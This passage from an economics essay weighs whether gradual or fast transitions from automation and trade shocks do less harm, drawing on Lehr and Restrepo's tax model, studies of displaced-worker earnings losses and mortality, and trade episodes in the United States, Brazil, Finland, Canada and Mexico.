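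At those rates, half the workers would still be on their islands after 26 and 39 years, respectively. In the model, 2 percent of workers also retire each year and their successors start elsewhere, which shortens these periods to about 15 and 18 years.

Slow change helps through attrition across a whole occupation, because people leave before the worst of the wage cut arrives. In routine jobs, 4.7 percent of workers move out or retire each year. An immediate wage cut hits everyone in the occupation, while one that comes ten years later hits only about 63 percent of those workers.

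A tax on the machine holds the island's wage up, because employers compare a worker's pay with the machine's price including tax. Lehr and Restrepo derive the tax that maximises welfare at each date. For a given technology, it is the sum over all islands of:

(island's wage bill ÷ spending on the technology) × (value of an extra dollar on the island ÷ average value − 1) × (percentage fall in the island's wage when use of the technology rises by 1 percent)

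The first term is the island's wage bill, which shrinks as people leave, so the best tax eventually falls to zero. The middle term measures how much more an extra dollar helps people on the island than people in general. In the paper's calibration, someone who spends half as much as another person gains four times as much from a dollar. If a dollar were worth the same to everyone, the tax would be zero from the start. The last term measures how much good the tax can do, which is very little if using less of the technology barely raises the island's wage.

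For both American cases, they recommend temporary taxes of roughly 5 to 10 percent during the first decade, shrinking afterward. In their detailed results, the tax goes as high as 16 percent, depending on whether households can borrow or share the risk of being stuck. Without a tax, the automation of routine jobs lowers affected workers' welfare by 1 to 3 percent, measured as an equivalent loss of consumption, and raises everyone else's by 8 percent. The tax raises affected workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2 points.

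Workers affected by Chinese imports, who are 1.6 percent of the workforce, lose 10 to 12 percent without the tax and 1 to 3 points less with it. Slowing the adjustment helps these workers, but most of their loss comes from the change itself.

When households can save, the best policy shuts out the new technology almost completely for the first four or five years. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing the technology and committing to deploy it gradually six years later. Part of the benefit therefore comes from advance notice rather than a longer transition.

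A tax that holds up workers' pay also gives them less reason to leave, which was Mussa's objection to lingering tariffs. Lehr and Restrepo account for this by letting workers choose how much effort to put into moving. The best tax then falls faster, and in some versions of the model it becomes a subsidy for the technology after a few decades. Because workers can see that the tax will stop protecting their island, they have a reason to leave while it still supports them.

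In their model, a government that could identify workers on the affected islands and pay them directly would have no reason to tax the technology. In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone's pay fell because of a machine or for some other reason, and broad benefits go mostly to people the technology never affected. With existing American taxes and benefits, the best tax on the technology is smaller and ends sooner, but it is not zero.

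### Colombia's tariff cut

In 1990, Colombia's government planned to lower its tariffs gradually, but it then cut them quickly because it feared that firms would not restructure if the reform was slow and that opponents might stop the reform halfway. Effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, fell from about 75 percent to about 25 percent in two years. Imports rose from 10 percent of national income in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993.

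Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3 percent of workers in the affected jobs moved each year. They have no direct data on what happened to individual workers, so they infer the rate from an earlier finding that a tariff cut of ten percentage points lowered an industry's relative wages by 1 percent. Because so few workers moved, they conclude that the reform was too fast.

Their preferred policy is less gradual than that conclusion suggests. Measured relative to its final level, Colombian protection started at about 40 percent. The policy cuts it at once to between 6 and 14 percent, then slowly to between 1 and 5 percent in 2020, so about two-thirds or more of the cut comes immediately. The actual speed would have been right only if about 20 percent of affected workers had moved each year, nearly seven times the estimated rate. At 20 percent a year, almost two-thirds of workers would have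 left within five years, compared with about one in seven at the estimated 3 percent.

The quick reform reduced affected workers' welfare by 10 to 12 percent and raised everyone else's by 2.4 percent. The slower path would have made the loss 1 to 2 points smaller and everyone else's gain 0.1 to 0.2 points smaller. But affected workers were only 3.4 percent of the workforce, so their improvement averages 0.03 to 0.07 points across all workers, which is less than the others would give up. The case for the slower reform therefore depends on giving more weight to a dollar lost by a badly hit household than to a dollar gained by a comfortable one, as the tax formula does.

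Lehr and Restrepo also in effect assume that going slowly would not have made opponents more likely to block the reform, which was the government's reason for hurrying. Averaged in the same way, the quick reform raised welfare by about 1.9 percent. If going slowly had added even a 4 percent chance that opponents would block the whole reform, the expected loss would have exceeded the benefit of the slower pace to affected workers. Nobody knows how much going slowly would have raised that chance.

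### Taxing a technology or slowing its progress

A transition can be slower because a government taxes the technology, so that firms adopt it later, or because the technology itself improves more slowly. Lehr and Restrepo show that the two causes have different effects on welfare, even though both keep the wages of affected workers higher for longer.

Suppose firms spend $1 billion a year on a machine, and the government taxes it at 1 percent. Any firm that saves more than 1 percent by using the machine still buys it, so the tax deters only purchases that were barely worth making. If firms buy 2 percent fewer machines, $20 million of purchases disappear. Each would have saved between nothing and 1 percent, so society loses about $100,000. The government also collects nearly $10 million, but that money is not lost, because the government can return it to households.

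Now suppose there is no tax, but slower research leaves the machine 1 percent more expensive to make. Firms pay about $10 million more for the same machines, and nobody receives the money. This loss is about a hundred times the loss from the tax.

Economists call the loss from a small tax second-order because it grows with the square of the tax. In this example, a 10 percent tax wastes about $10 million, a hundred times as much as a 1 percent tax. The loss from a worse machine is first-order, meaning it grows in proportion to the extra cost, so a machine that costs 10 percent more wastes about $100 million. The benefit to affected workers is first-order in both cases. A small enough temporary tax therefore raises welfare whenever those workers need the money more than others do, while slower progress may raise or lower welfare. In a slide, Lehr and Restrepo advise taxing the technology rather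 than making it worse.

They checked whether slower progress would have helped in the two American cases. If the technology for automating routine jobs had advanced at half the speed and reached the same final level, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower. Halving the speed at which Chinese exporters became more productive would have lowered welfare by 0.05 percent. Both figures assume no taxes to protect workers. With the best taxes in place, faster progress always raises welfare in their model, because the government can reproduce the slower path by raising the tax, and it keeps the revenue.

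In theory, slower progress could still help even without such taxes. This is more likely if workers move slowly, if the affected workers become much poorer than everyone else, or if most of the technology's advances come early.

The advice to tax also depends on conditions that may not hold. A government has to identify which machines replace workers, tax them in time, and then remove the tax while the industries it protects lobby to keep it. Lehr and Restrepo also assume technology improves at the same rate however many firms use it. If developers learn from their customers, a tax that delays adoption will also slow progress, causing some of the larger, first-order loss.

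### Why the two models disagree about slower progress

Levy Yeyati's κ is the speed of adoption, so his conclusion is compatible with a temporary tax. Both models support delaying the use of a technology when its arrival would leave many people worse off. They differ in what happens to a displaced worker when more people are displaced.

| | Levy Yeyati | Lehr and Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect on the worker | Loses the job and retrains | Keeps working for lower pay |
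| Chance of recovering when many others are affected | Lower, because more people give up | The same |
| Worst outcome | Leaves the labour force for good | Waits a long time to move |
| Source of the main numbers | Mostly illustrative values | Past changes in wages and imports |

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, each person's chance of leaving an island is the same however many others are trying to leave. Slower progress therefore gives people more time to leave or save before their pay falls, but it does not improve their chance of finding other work. Lehr and Restrepo say that congestion would be an important reason for gradualism and that they left it out of their calculations.

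This omission could change their answer. The routine jobs that machines took over made up about 28 percent of employment, so a gain of about 1.5 percent for each affected worker would offset a loss of 0.42 percent spread over everyone. If halving the speed of automation had eased congestion enough to give those workers a larger gain than that, slower progress would have been better overall. For Chinese imports, which affected far fewer people, the corresponding figure is about 3 percent.

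The low rates of movement may reflect congestion, because Lehr and Restrepo estimated them from periods when many people in the same occupations and industries were affected at once. Only 1.8 percent of the workers facing Chinese competition moved to other work each year. If that rate was low partly because so many others were looking, more workers would have moved during a slower shock, and the calculation understates what they would have gained from it.

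## Does each lost job cost more when many are lost at once?

Studies that follow people for decades after they lose their jobs can help show how much congestion matters in practice, which the models of Levy Yeyati and of Lehr and Restrepo do not. If each person loses more when many others lose their jobs at the same time, p in the worked example is above 1.

### Measuring the loss

A displaced worker's loss is the gap between what she earns and what she would have earned if she had kept her job. Researchers estimate the second figure from the earnings of similar people who kept their jobs. Simply comparing everyone who left a job with everyone who stayed would be misleading, because firms often dismiss their least productive workers first, and earnings records rarely show whether someone quit. Researchers therefore usually study people with several years' service who leave a firm while it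 is shedding at least 30 percent of its staff. Few of them left by choice, and a firm cutting that many jobs is less able to dismiss only its least productive workers.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, applied this method to the Social Security records of American men aged 50 or under with at least three years' service at firms with 50 or more employees. They compared the yearly earnings of displaced men with those of similar men who stayed, counting years without work as zero. They then added up the gaps over twenty years, discounting future losses by 5 percent a year. Under this method, a man on $40,000 who falls $8,000 behind in the first year and $4,000 behind in each of the next nineteen loses about 1.4 years of his old pay.

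The average loss was 1.7 years' pay, but it depended heavily on when the man lost his job:

| National unemployment rate at displacement | Loss, in years of earlier pay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 |

Men displaced in recessions earned 39 percent less in the first year, compared with 25 percent less for men displaced in expansions. Ten to twenty years later, men displaced in recessions were still earning 15 to 20 percent less, and those displaced in expansions about 10 percent less.

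Each extra percentage point of unemployment added about 0.23 years' pay to the loss, with a margin of error from roughly 0.07 to 0.39. The bottom row of the table covers only about 24 months, all in the early 1980s, so it may partly reflect something peculiar to that recession.

Where people lose their jobs can matter as much as when. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The unequal consequences of job loss across countries*, applied the same method to seven European countries and found losses three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden.

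### Weak demand or too many job seekers?

The main objection to using these American figures is that laid-off workers in a recession face more competitors for each job and, because firms have stopped hiring, fewer openings. A technology that displaced workers while the rest of the economy kept growing would add competitors without removing openings elsewhere. The figures may therefore overstate how much speed alone increases the harm from each lost job.

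Using German records, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* that earnings losses after displacement nearly double in downturns. Men displaced at the peak of the business cycle lost about 13 percent of their earnings in the first years afterward, and men displaced at the trough lost 25 percent. Unemployment benefits replaced only about a quarter of lost earnings, partly because they do not cover lower pay in a new job.

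Schmieder and colleagues matched each displaced man with a similar man who had not been displaced. In recessions, displaced men more often ended up at firms that pay less for the same worker, which accounted for about half of their extra wage loss. Changes in who lost their jobs explained almost none of the extra loss.

Men who were out of work longer also returned to lower wages, and the average spell without a job was a little over two months in expansions and about twice that in recessions. This explanation overlaps with the one about lower-paying firms, because the men who searched longest tended to end up at those firms.

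According to Schmieder and colleagues, workers who lose their jobs in a recession end up at worse employers because the mix of firms that are hiring changes. That change would be an effect of weak demand, so it need not happen when a technology displaces people in a growing economy. But crowding could also push workers to worse employers, since better-paying firms can take only so many applicants. The German data do not separate the two explanations.

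Weak demand is also partly a result of layoffs. People who lose their jobs spend less in local shops, and those shops then need fewer staff. Estimates that exclude the whole effect of weak demand would therefore leave out some of the harm that mass displacement causes.

### Large and small layoffs

The usual method also counts people as displaced only if they lost their jobs in a mass layoff, so it can compare mass layoffs in good and bad years but can't compare mass layoffs with scattered ones. Cederlöf (2025), in *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss*, calculates that mass layoffs accounted for only about 8 percent of involuntary job losses in the United States between 2003 and 2012.

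To study smaller layoffs, Cederlöf used a Swedish law under which firms generally have to dismiss their most recent hires first. If a plant cuts five of its twenty welders, the fifth most recent hire loses his job and the sixth keeps his, although they may have started only a month apart. Comparing workers just on either side of the cut-off largely removes the effect of employers choosing whom to dismiss. But firms do not follow the rule strictly, so being just below the cut-off in seniority raised the chance of losing the job by only 11 to 13 percentage points, which makes the estimates imprecise.

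Cederlöf studied layoffs of at least five people between 2005 and 2015. Displaced workers earned about 40 percent less than their colleagues after one to two years, but caught up within seven. This recovery came from the smaller layoffs, which affected less than about a fifth of the plant's workers. Seven to ten years after larger layoffs, displaced workers still earned about 70,000 kronor a year less (roughly $9,000 at 2005 exchange rates). The difference remained when Cederlöf adjusted for age, length of service, industry and the date of the layoff. Because the adjustment included the date, a recession is not an obvious explanation.

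Cederlöf's study comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of the number of people displaced, but it may not be measuring congestion, meaning competition among job seekers. Cederlöf defines the size of a layoff as a share of the plant's staff, so a 30 percent cut at a plant with 60 employees puts only 18 people on the job market. If congestion were the cause, the same percentage cut should do much more harm at a plant with 2,000 employees. But losses varied far less with the size of the firm than with the share of staff it dismissed.

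People from small and large layoffs lost about the same amount of working time in the first three years, and the gap in earnings opened later. That timing doesn't fit a simple queue for jobs either, because competition should be worst just after the layoff. But large layoffs did push more people into unemployment lasting at least six months, and some of them eventually left the labour force.

Chance may have exaggerated the contrast between small and large layoffs. In the smallest quarter of layoffs, people just on the losing side of the cut-off later earned more than the colleagues who stayed, which is unlikely to be an effect of losing a job. Davis and von Wachter also report similar losses whether they define a mass layoff as a cut of at least 30 percent or at least 80 percent, which would be surprising if losses kept rising with the share dismissed. Small layoffs may well do less lasting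 damage to each person dismissed, but the reason is still unclear.

### Damage to the surrounding area

A mass layoff can also harm people who never worked for the firm. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2020) found that German districts lost many more jobs than the original layoff destroyed. It studied 62 events in which a large plant cut at least 500 jobs, and compared each district with another that had a similar mix of industries.

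The average plant employed about 8,100 people and cut 1,700 jobs, or 1.9 percent of all jobs in its district. Four years later, the district had lost 3.7 percent of its jobs relative to the comparison district. Other firms accounted for about 35 percent of that loss, or roughly one job for every two cut at the plant. These firms did not begin to shrink until a year after the layoff, which makes it less likely that a shock had hit the whole area.

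Other firms in the plant's own industry suffered most. Gathmann and colleagues attribute much of this to the loss of advantages firms get from being close to one another, such as a large pool of trained workers. Lower local spending also contributed.

Individual workers fared better than the district as a whole. Among everyone employed there before the layoff, workers under 50 were hardly less likely to have a job four years later, because many found work elsewhere. Those over 50 rarely moved, and their employment rate fell by 3.4 percentage points. SNS's *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023) describes a similar pattern among people who are themselves laid off, in which older, less-educated manufacturing workers in rural areas tend to lose the most.

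These spillovers increase the total harm, but they put p above 1 only if larger layoffs cause more damage for each job lost. There is some evidence that they do. Gathmann and colleagues note that two studies of smaller job losses found no spillovers. In *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, vom Berge and Schmillen (2023) even found that spillovers soften the effect of German mass layoffs on local employment. Perhaps neighbouring firms can absorb a few dozen workers but not 1,700. But the studies also differ in ways other than layoff size, so this evidence is only suggestive.

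A slower layoff would not necessarily prevent the spillovers. In the model that Gathmann and colleagues use, the productivity of local firms depends on how many jobs the area has, regardless of how quickly other jobs were lost. A plant that shed the same 1,700 jobs over ten years would eventually do the same damage to neighbouring firms, although those firms' workers would have more time to move or retire.

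### Deaths after displacement

Lost earnings don't include some of the worst harm. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked Pennsylvania employment records to death records up to 2006. They compared men displaced in mass layoffs between 1980 and 1986 with similar men who were not. All the men had worked mainly for one employer from 1974 to 1979.

In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The increase shrank quickly, but after twenty years the rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If it stayed that high, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. Displacement had little effect on the death rate of men close to retirement.

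Sick workers might be the first to lose their jobs, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter looked at everyone employed by the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, and got consistent results.

The study did not test whether each displaced man was more likely to die when more men lost their jobs. The link between crowding and mortality is indirect, through earnings. Men with larger earnings losses tended to have larger increases in mortality, and lower average earnings could explain half to three-quarters of the long-run increase. If that relationship is causal, crowding also shortens lives when it deepens earnings losses.

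The size of the effect may be different in other places. Pennsylvania's recession was unusually severe, and Sullivan and von Wachter think their figures may somewhat overstate the average effect of displacement. European studies found higher mortality after job loss in Sweden and Norway but not in Finland. Death rates in the whole population tend to fall during recessions. This is compatible with the Pennsylvania result because most people keep their jobs in a recession, and a temporary slowdown may give them more time for exercise or sleep without much reducing their lifetime income.

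### How large is p?

In the opening formula, the harm to each displaced worker is proportional to the yearly rate of displacement raised to the power p − 1. We can therefore roughly estimate p from how much that rate rose and how much more each displaced worker lost.

Between 1980 and 1983, the yearly displacement rate among the long-serving men in Davis and von Wachter's data rose from 1.9 to 5.0 percent, while national unemployment rose from 7.1 to 9.6 percent. Based on their fitted line, each displaced man lost about 2.1 years' pay at 7.1 percent unemployment and 2.7 years' pay at 9.6 percent. Displacement was 2.6 times as high and the loss per man was nearly 1.3 times as large, so p is about 1.25. With the margin of error in the slope alone, p ranges from roughly 1.1 to 1.4.

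Other comparisons give different answers:

| Comparison | Ratio of displacement | Ratio of loss per worker | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980 and 1983 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| United States, lowest and highest unemployment bands | 2.6 (assumed) | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Sweden, small and large layoffs, first six years | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sweden, small and large layoffs, ten years | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

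The second row depends on the assumption that displacement differed as much between the extreme bands as between 1980 and 1983. The Swedish rows compare layoffs by the share of a plant's staff dismissed, not by the share of a country's workers displaced in a year. The last row also sets the long-run loss from small layoffs to zero. The two Swedish figures differ only because of the estimates for years seven to ten, which are imprecise.

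The estimates in the American rows are based on the assumption that the number of people displaced caused the whole difference. If weak demand caused half of the extra loss, the first estimate would fall from 1.25 to about 1.1 and the second from 2.0 to about 1.6.

Other considerations suggest the estimates are too low. Davis and von Wachter averaged each year's results with those for men displaced in the following two years, which shrinks the measured difference between good and bad years. The estimates also measure lost pay rather than harm, and losing two years' pay may do more than twice as much harm as losing one year's, especially to a family without savings.

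Most plausibly, p is somewhat above 1, perhaps between 1.1 and 1.5, though the evidence does not exclude 2. Levy Yeyati's simulations imply about 1.4. All of this evidence comes from years when employers displaced at most about 5 percent of long-serving men, and harm could rise more steeply if they displaced a larger share.

The best speed depends heavily on whether p is 1.25 or 2. Spreading the same layoffs over twice as many years halves the harm from displacement at p = 2, but reduces it by only 16 percent at p = 1.25. In the opening example, with c and f both equal to 1, the best length for the transition is ten years at p = 2 and a little over three at p = 1.25.

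## What do sudden and phased trade shocks show?

Finland lost most of its exports to the Soviet Union within a few months in 1991, while the United States took up to fifteen years to remove its tariffs on some Mexican goods. Comparing trade shocks that differ this much in speed could help show whether fast transitions do more harm. Economists have studied these shocks closely, but usually not to make that comparison.

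A typical study compares places or workers within one trade shock. Suppose imports of Chinese furniture surge, and a town full of furniture factories loses 5 percent more of its jobs than a town with none. The surge was equally fast for both towns, so the gap measures the effect of exposure, not the effect of speed. It also leaves out effects the towns share, such as cheaper furniture. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Places versus people*, a study of Chinese competition in the United States, that their estimates are relative in this sense.

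Trade agreements often remove some tariffs at once and phase out others over ten years. Comparing the two would make slow cuts look worse than they are, because negotiators tend to give the longest timetables to the industries they expect to suffer most. In the Canada–US Free Trade Agreement of 1989, most tariffs fell in equal steps over the same ten years, so *The Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* (Kovak and Morrow, 2024) uses differences in the size of the cuts instead.

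Any evidence about the effect of speed therefore has to come from comparing whole episodes. The episodes also differed in size, in how much notice people had, and in whether the other country opened its market in return, so the comparisons are only suggestive.

### Chinese competition in the United States

Chinese products made up 0.7 percent of the manufactured goods Americans bought in 1991, 2.0 percent in 2000 and 7.9 percent in 2007. About four-fifths of the increase came after 2000, and the share levelled off after 2007.

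Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2014), in *Trade Adjustment*, used Social Security records to follow people who worked in manufacturing in 1991. They predicted each industry's exposure to Chinese competition from the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries, because American imports can also rise when Americans want more of an industry's products, which would hide the harm from competition. Between 1992 and 2007, a worker whose industry was at the 75th percentile of exposure earned less in total than one whose industry was at the 25th. The difference was 46 percent of one year's pay, or $18,400 for someone earning $40,000 a year.

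This is much less than the 1.7 years' pay that the average displaced man lost in Davis and von Wachter's study, but many of the workers compared here never lost their jobs. The 75th percentile is also far from the worst case, since Chinese imports grew by about 7 percent of the market in an industry at that level and by about 25 percent in one at the 90th. If losses rise in proportion to exposure, workers at the 90th percentile lost about 1.7 years' pay relative to those at the 10th.

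High earners lost little, and those who left their employers often left manufacturing too. Low-paid workers tended to move to other factories, where many faced Chinese competition again. A shock that reaches one industry after another can displace the same person twice. If it had reached all these industries at once, some of these workers might have left manufacturing the first time. This is one argument for speed, although a clear warning about which industries were next could have had the same effect.

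Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, looked at local areas for nearly a decade after the shock levelled off, which they date to 2010. In 2019, more exposed areas still had fewer manufacturing jobs, lower overall employment rates and lower income per person. They also report that 86 percent of the net loss of manufacturing jobs showed up as a lower overall employment rate, so other work had absorbed very little of it.

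*Places versus people* followed both individuals and areas and found that they recovered differently. By 2019, exposed areas had more than replaced the jobs they lost, mainly in services such as shops, restaurants and schools. But the share of residents with a job was still lower than in other areas, because fewer people had moved away. About 60 percent of the extra jobs were in the lowest-paid third of the earnings distribution.

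Former factory workers filled roughly a tenth of the new service jobs. Most of these jobs went to immigrants and to people who had been too young to work in 2000. For each standard deviation of exposure, the employment rate of people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 was about one percentage point lower in 2010 and a third of a point lower in 2019. As a group, their employment had nearly recovered, but Autor and colleagues found that they did not fully recover their lost earnings. The areas adjusted largely because a new generation of workers replaced the old one, as Adão and colleagues predict for technologies that require new skills.

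### Brazil and Finland

In the early 1990s, Brazil cut its average tariff from 30.5 to 12.8 percent. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, compared regions whose industries lost a lot of tariff protection with regions whose industries lost little. Formal employment (registered jobs with legal protections) and formal earnings fell behind in the harder-hit regions. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after twenty years as after ten.

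If the gap widened steadily within each decade, a study that ended after ten years would have missed about four-fifths of the cumulative loss over those twenty years.

Standard theory predicts instead that the gap will close as people leave regions where wages have fallen. In Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's working paper *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, the working-age population of the harder-hit regions did not respond to the shock. More people there were out of work for years, and many of them eventually took informal jobs. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak attribute the widening gap partly to businesses responding slowly. A factory that has lost its tariff protection may keep running until its machines wear out and then not replace them. As firms disappear, those that remain in the region also become less productive. As with the spillovers from German mass layoffs, cutting tariffs more slowly might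 have postponed much of this decline without preventing it, since tariffs would have ended up equally low.

Finland's shock was far more abrupt. According to the Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Can large trade shocks cause crises?*, Finnish exports to the Soviet Union fell from 2.4 to 0.8 percent of national income in the winter of 1991. *The Local Scarring Effect of Negative Trade Shocks* (Costinot, Sarvimäki and Vogel, 2024) compares workers whose employers depended heavily on Soviet orders with workers in the same area whose employers did not. Earnings fell further for workers at the dependent employers, and this gap was persistently larger in areas where the shock hit more employers.

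Suppose two welders work for firms that have each lost a third of their orders, one in a town where other firms are doing well and the other in a town where most firms had Soviet customers. The Finnish results suggest that the second welder loses more, for years. Congestion would produce this pattern, so the results are further evidence that p is above 1. They are also more direct evidence than the comparison of recessions with expansions, because both firms lose their orders in the same national economy. However, lower spending in the second town could have a similar effect.

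*Exposure(s) to Trade and Earnings Dynamics* (Kovak 2022) summarises the explanation given in an earlier version of the study. Because employers find it hard to cut wages, the explanation goes, they respond to a sudden fall in demand by cutting jobs, and wages decline slowly afterward. If so, speed also matters because a slower fall in demand gives firms time to let inflation reduce real wages. A firm that freezes pay for four years while prices rise by 2 percent a year reduces real wages by almost 8 percent without cutting anyone's nominal pay. A firm that loses its main customer over one winter has no time to do this and is more likely to dismiss people.

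The Finnish evidence is hard to interpret because the country was in a depression from 1990 to 1993. Gorodnichenko, Mendoza and Tesar (2008) blamed the depression on the Soviet trade collapse. The journal article *Can large trade shocks cause crises?* (Gulan, Haavio and Kilponen, 2021) attributed only part of it to lost trade and gave domestic shocks a major role. If the later article is right, workers hurt by the loss of Soviet orders were looking for jobs in an economy that was also failing for other reasons, so their lasting losses overstate the effect of a sudden trade shock alone.

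### Canada's ten-year timetable

Between 1989 and 1998, Canada removed its tariffs on American goods, which had averaged about 9 percent, and the United States removed its lower tariffs on Canadian goods. Trefler (2004), in *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, found that employment fell by 12 percent in the industries with the deepest Canadian tariff cuts, while output per worker rose by 15 percent.

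Kovak and Morrow used tax records to follow Canadian manufacturing workers until 2004. Among those with steady work before the agreement, they compared people at the 75th and 25th percentiles of tariff cuts. Over sixteen years, the more exposed group lost an estimated 2.3 percent of one year's pay relative to the less exposed group, which is not reliably different from zero. The simplest comparable estimate for Chinese competition in the United States is 38 percent. Canadians in the affected industries spent less time with their original employers but made up the lost earnings elsewhere, even though national unemployment rose from 7.6 percent in 1989 to 11.4 percent in 1993.

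The affected industries shrank in much the way that gradualists would hope. Kovak and Morrow found no increase in mass layoffs from the tariff cuts, but they did find one from Chinese imports into Canada. The two shocks also reduced industry employment in different ways:

| Source of the reduction in employment growth | Canadian tariff cuts | Chinese imports into Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people starting their first jobs | 63% | 46% |
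| Fewer people already in manufacturing | 9% | 30% |
| Fewer people from other sectors or out of work | 28% | 24% |

These shares are imprecise, but the comparison is useful because both shocks hit the same country, with the same labour laws and benefits. The tariff cuts mainly affected future recruits, so fewer existing workers had to leave.

The 2.3 percent figure therefore also leaves out many of the people affected. Kovak and Morrow's earnings sample includes only people born between 1940 and 1964 who already had manufacturing jobs. It excludes, for example, a nineteen-year-old who would have joined a furniture factory in 1993 but had to take a worse job. The estimate is also less reassuring for people who had irregular work before the agreement, whose estimated loss was nearly 3 percent of sixteen years' earnings, or more than half a year of their starting pay. That loss is too imprecisely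 estimated to distinguish from zero.

Kovak and Morrow attribute the small losses mainly to both countries cutting their tariffs. Workers who faced American competition often moved into related industries that were gaining American customers. If that is the main reason, making the same cuts all at once might have done only slightly more harm, because the new jobs would also have arrived sooner.

Measured by import growth, the Canadian shock was faster than the Chinese shock to the United States. Between 1988 and 2004, Canada's imports from the United States rose by about 40 percent of the Canadian market, or 2.5 points a year. Chinese imports into the United States rose by less than one point a year even between 2000 and 2007. The import figures exaggerate the displacement in Canada, because Canadian exports grew along with many of the extra imports. Still, they suggest that Canada's advantage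 may have come more from a published timetable and new customers than from a slow increase in competition.

### NAFTA and early adjustment

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which added Mexico in 1994, was also gradual and reciprocal. It took up to fifteen years to phase out American tariffs on three-quarters of the Mexican goods that still faced them.

*Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (Hakobyan and McLaren, 2016) compared American wages in the 1990 and 2000 censuses. It found that blue-collar wages grew much more slowly in the industries and places most vulnerable to Mexican imports. Wages also grew more slowly for service workers in those places, even though their jobs did not compete with imports. *The Impact of NAFTA on US Local Labor Market Employment* found that lower American tariffs reduced manufacturing employment and raised unemployment in more exposed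 regions.

NAFTA is therefore evidence that phasing in a change does not necessarily make it harmless. It also casts doubt on whether reciprocal market access generally reduces the harm. In a preliminary paper, *Local-Labor-Market Effects of NAFTA*, Hakobyan and McLaren (2018) found that blue-collar wages also grew more slowly in American industries and places that gained easier access to the Mexican market. They called the result surprising and offered only a tentative explanation. One possible reason it differs from Canada's is that Canadian workers gained access to a much larger economy than their own, while American workers gained access to a much smaller one.

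People seem to have reacted to NAFTA before the tariffs fell. Hakobyan and McLaren report, in a working-paper version of their study, strong evidence of adjustment in places that expected to lose protection but had not yet lost it. Workers there appear to have benefited for a time. Workers could benefit this way if some of them leave early and young people stay away. The tariff still supports demand for local products, so employers have to pay more to keep the workers who remain.

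Mussa expected this kind of benefit from announcing tariff cuts in advance. But NAFTA combined advance notice with gradual cuts, so its results do not show how much the gradual cuts added.

### Short shocks and long transitions

| Episode | What researchers compared | Size of the shock | When it arrived | Measured loss | How long the loss lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese competition in the United States | Workers and areas with more and less exposure | Chinese share of manufactured goods bought rose from 2.0% to 7.9% | Mostly 2000–07 | 46% of a year's pay over 1992–2007; lower local employment rates | Until at least 2019 |
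| Brazil's tariff cuts | Regions that lost more and less protection | Average tariff fell from 30.5% to 12.8% | Early 1990s | Lower formal employment and earnings | Still growing after two decades |
| Collapse of Finnish-Soviet trade | Workers and areas with more and less dependence on Soviet orders | Exports to the Soviet Union fell from 2.4% to 0.8% of national income | Winter 1991 | Lower earnings, especially in harder-hit areas | Persistent |
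| Canada–US agreement | Canadian workers in industries with larger and smaller tariff cuts | Average Canadian tariff on American goods fell from 9% to zero | 1989–98 | 2.3% of a year's pay over 1989–2004, not reliably different from zero | Little sign of lasting loss |
| NAFTA in the United States | Workers in more and less vulnerable industries and places | Tariffs on Mexican goods fell to zero | From 1994, over up to 15 years | Much slower blue-collar wage growth | Measured only to 2000 |

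The greatest difficulty for the case for speed is that the harm from a trade shock can last much longer than the shock itself. Most of the increase in Chinese competition arrived within seven years, but exposed areas still had lower employment rates more than a decade later. Brazil finished cutting tariffs in a few years, but regional losses kept growing for about two decades. In both cases the harm was continuing when the data ended, so it lasted longer than these figures show.

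A government that halves the length of a shock may therefore shorten the transition by much less than half. Suppose an area needs twelve years to recover after the last layoffs. A fourteen-year shock then leads to a twenty-six-year transition, and a seven-year shock to a nineteen-year one, which is only about a quarter shorter. Uncertainty and postponed plans make up f, the harm from each extra year. If they last until people have recovered, the total harm from them would also fall by about a quarter.

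Lasting harm also changes the best speed in the worked example. If each displaced worker suffers for twice as long, c, the scale of the harm from displacement, roughly doubles. The best length for the transition then becomes about 40 percent longer when p is 2 and about 75 percent longer when p is 1.25, but stays the same when p is 1. Lasting harm therefore strengthens the case for a gradual transition only if crowding makes each loss worse. Of the studies in this group, the Finnish one most directly supports that condition.

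Comparing the episodes does not settle how much a slower shock would have helped. The three fast ones did lasting harm and the Canadian agreement did little, but NAFTA was gradual and still did considerable harm. The shocks also differed in size, which makes the effect of speed hard to isolate. Brazil's average tariff fell by about 18 points, twice Canada's 9, in perhaps half the time.

### If people cannot move

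Advocates of speed can reasonably reply that the harm may have lasted so long because people could not move to better jobs and received little compensation, and that a slower shock would not have solved either problem.

There is good evidence that few people move away from areas hit by trade shocks. Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, noted that the migration economists had expected from areas facing Chinese competition mostly did not happen. *Places versus people* found that manufacturing workers in more exposed areas even became less likely to take a job in another area, by 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Brazil's working-age population also stayed where it was.

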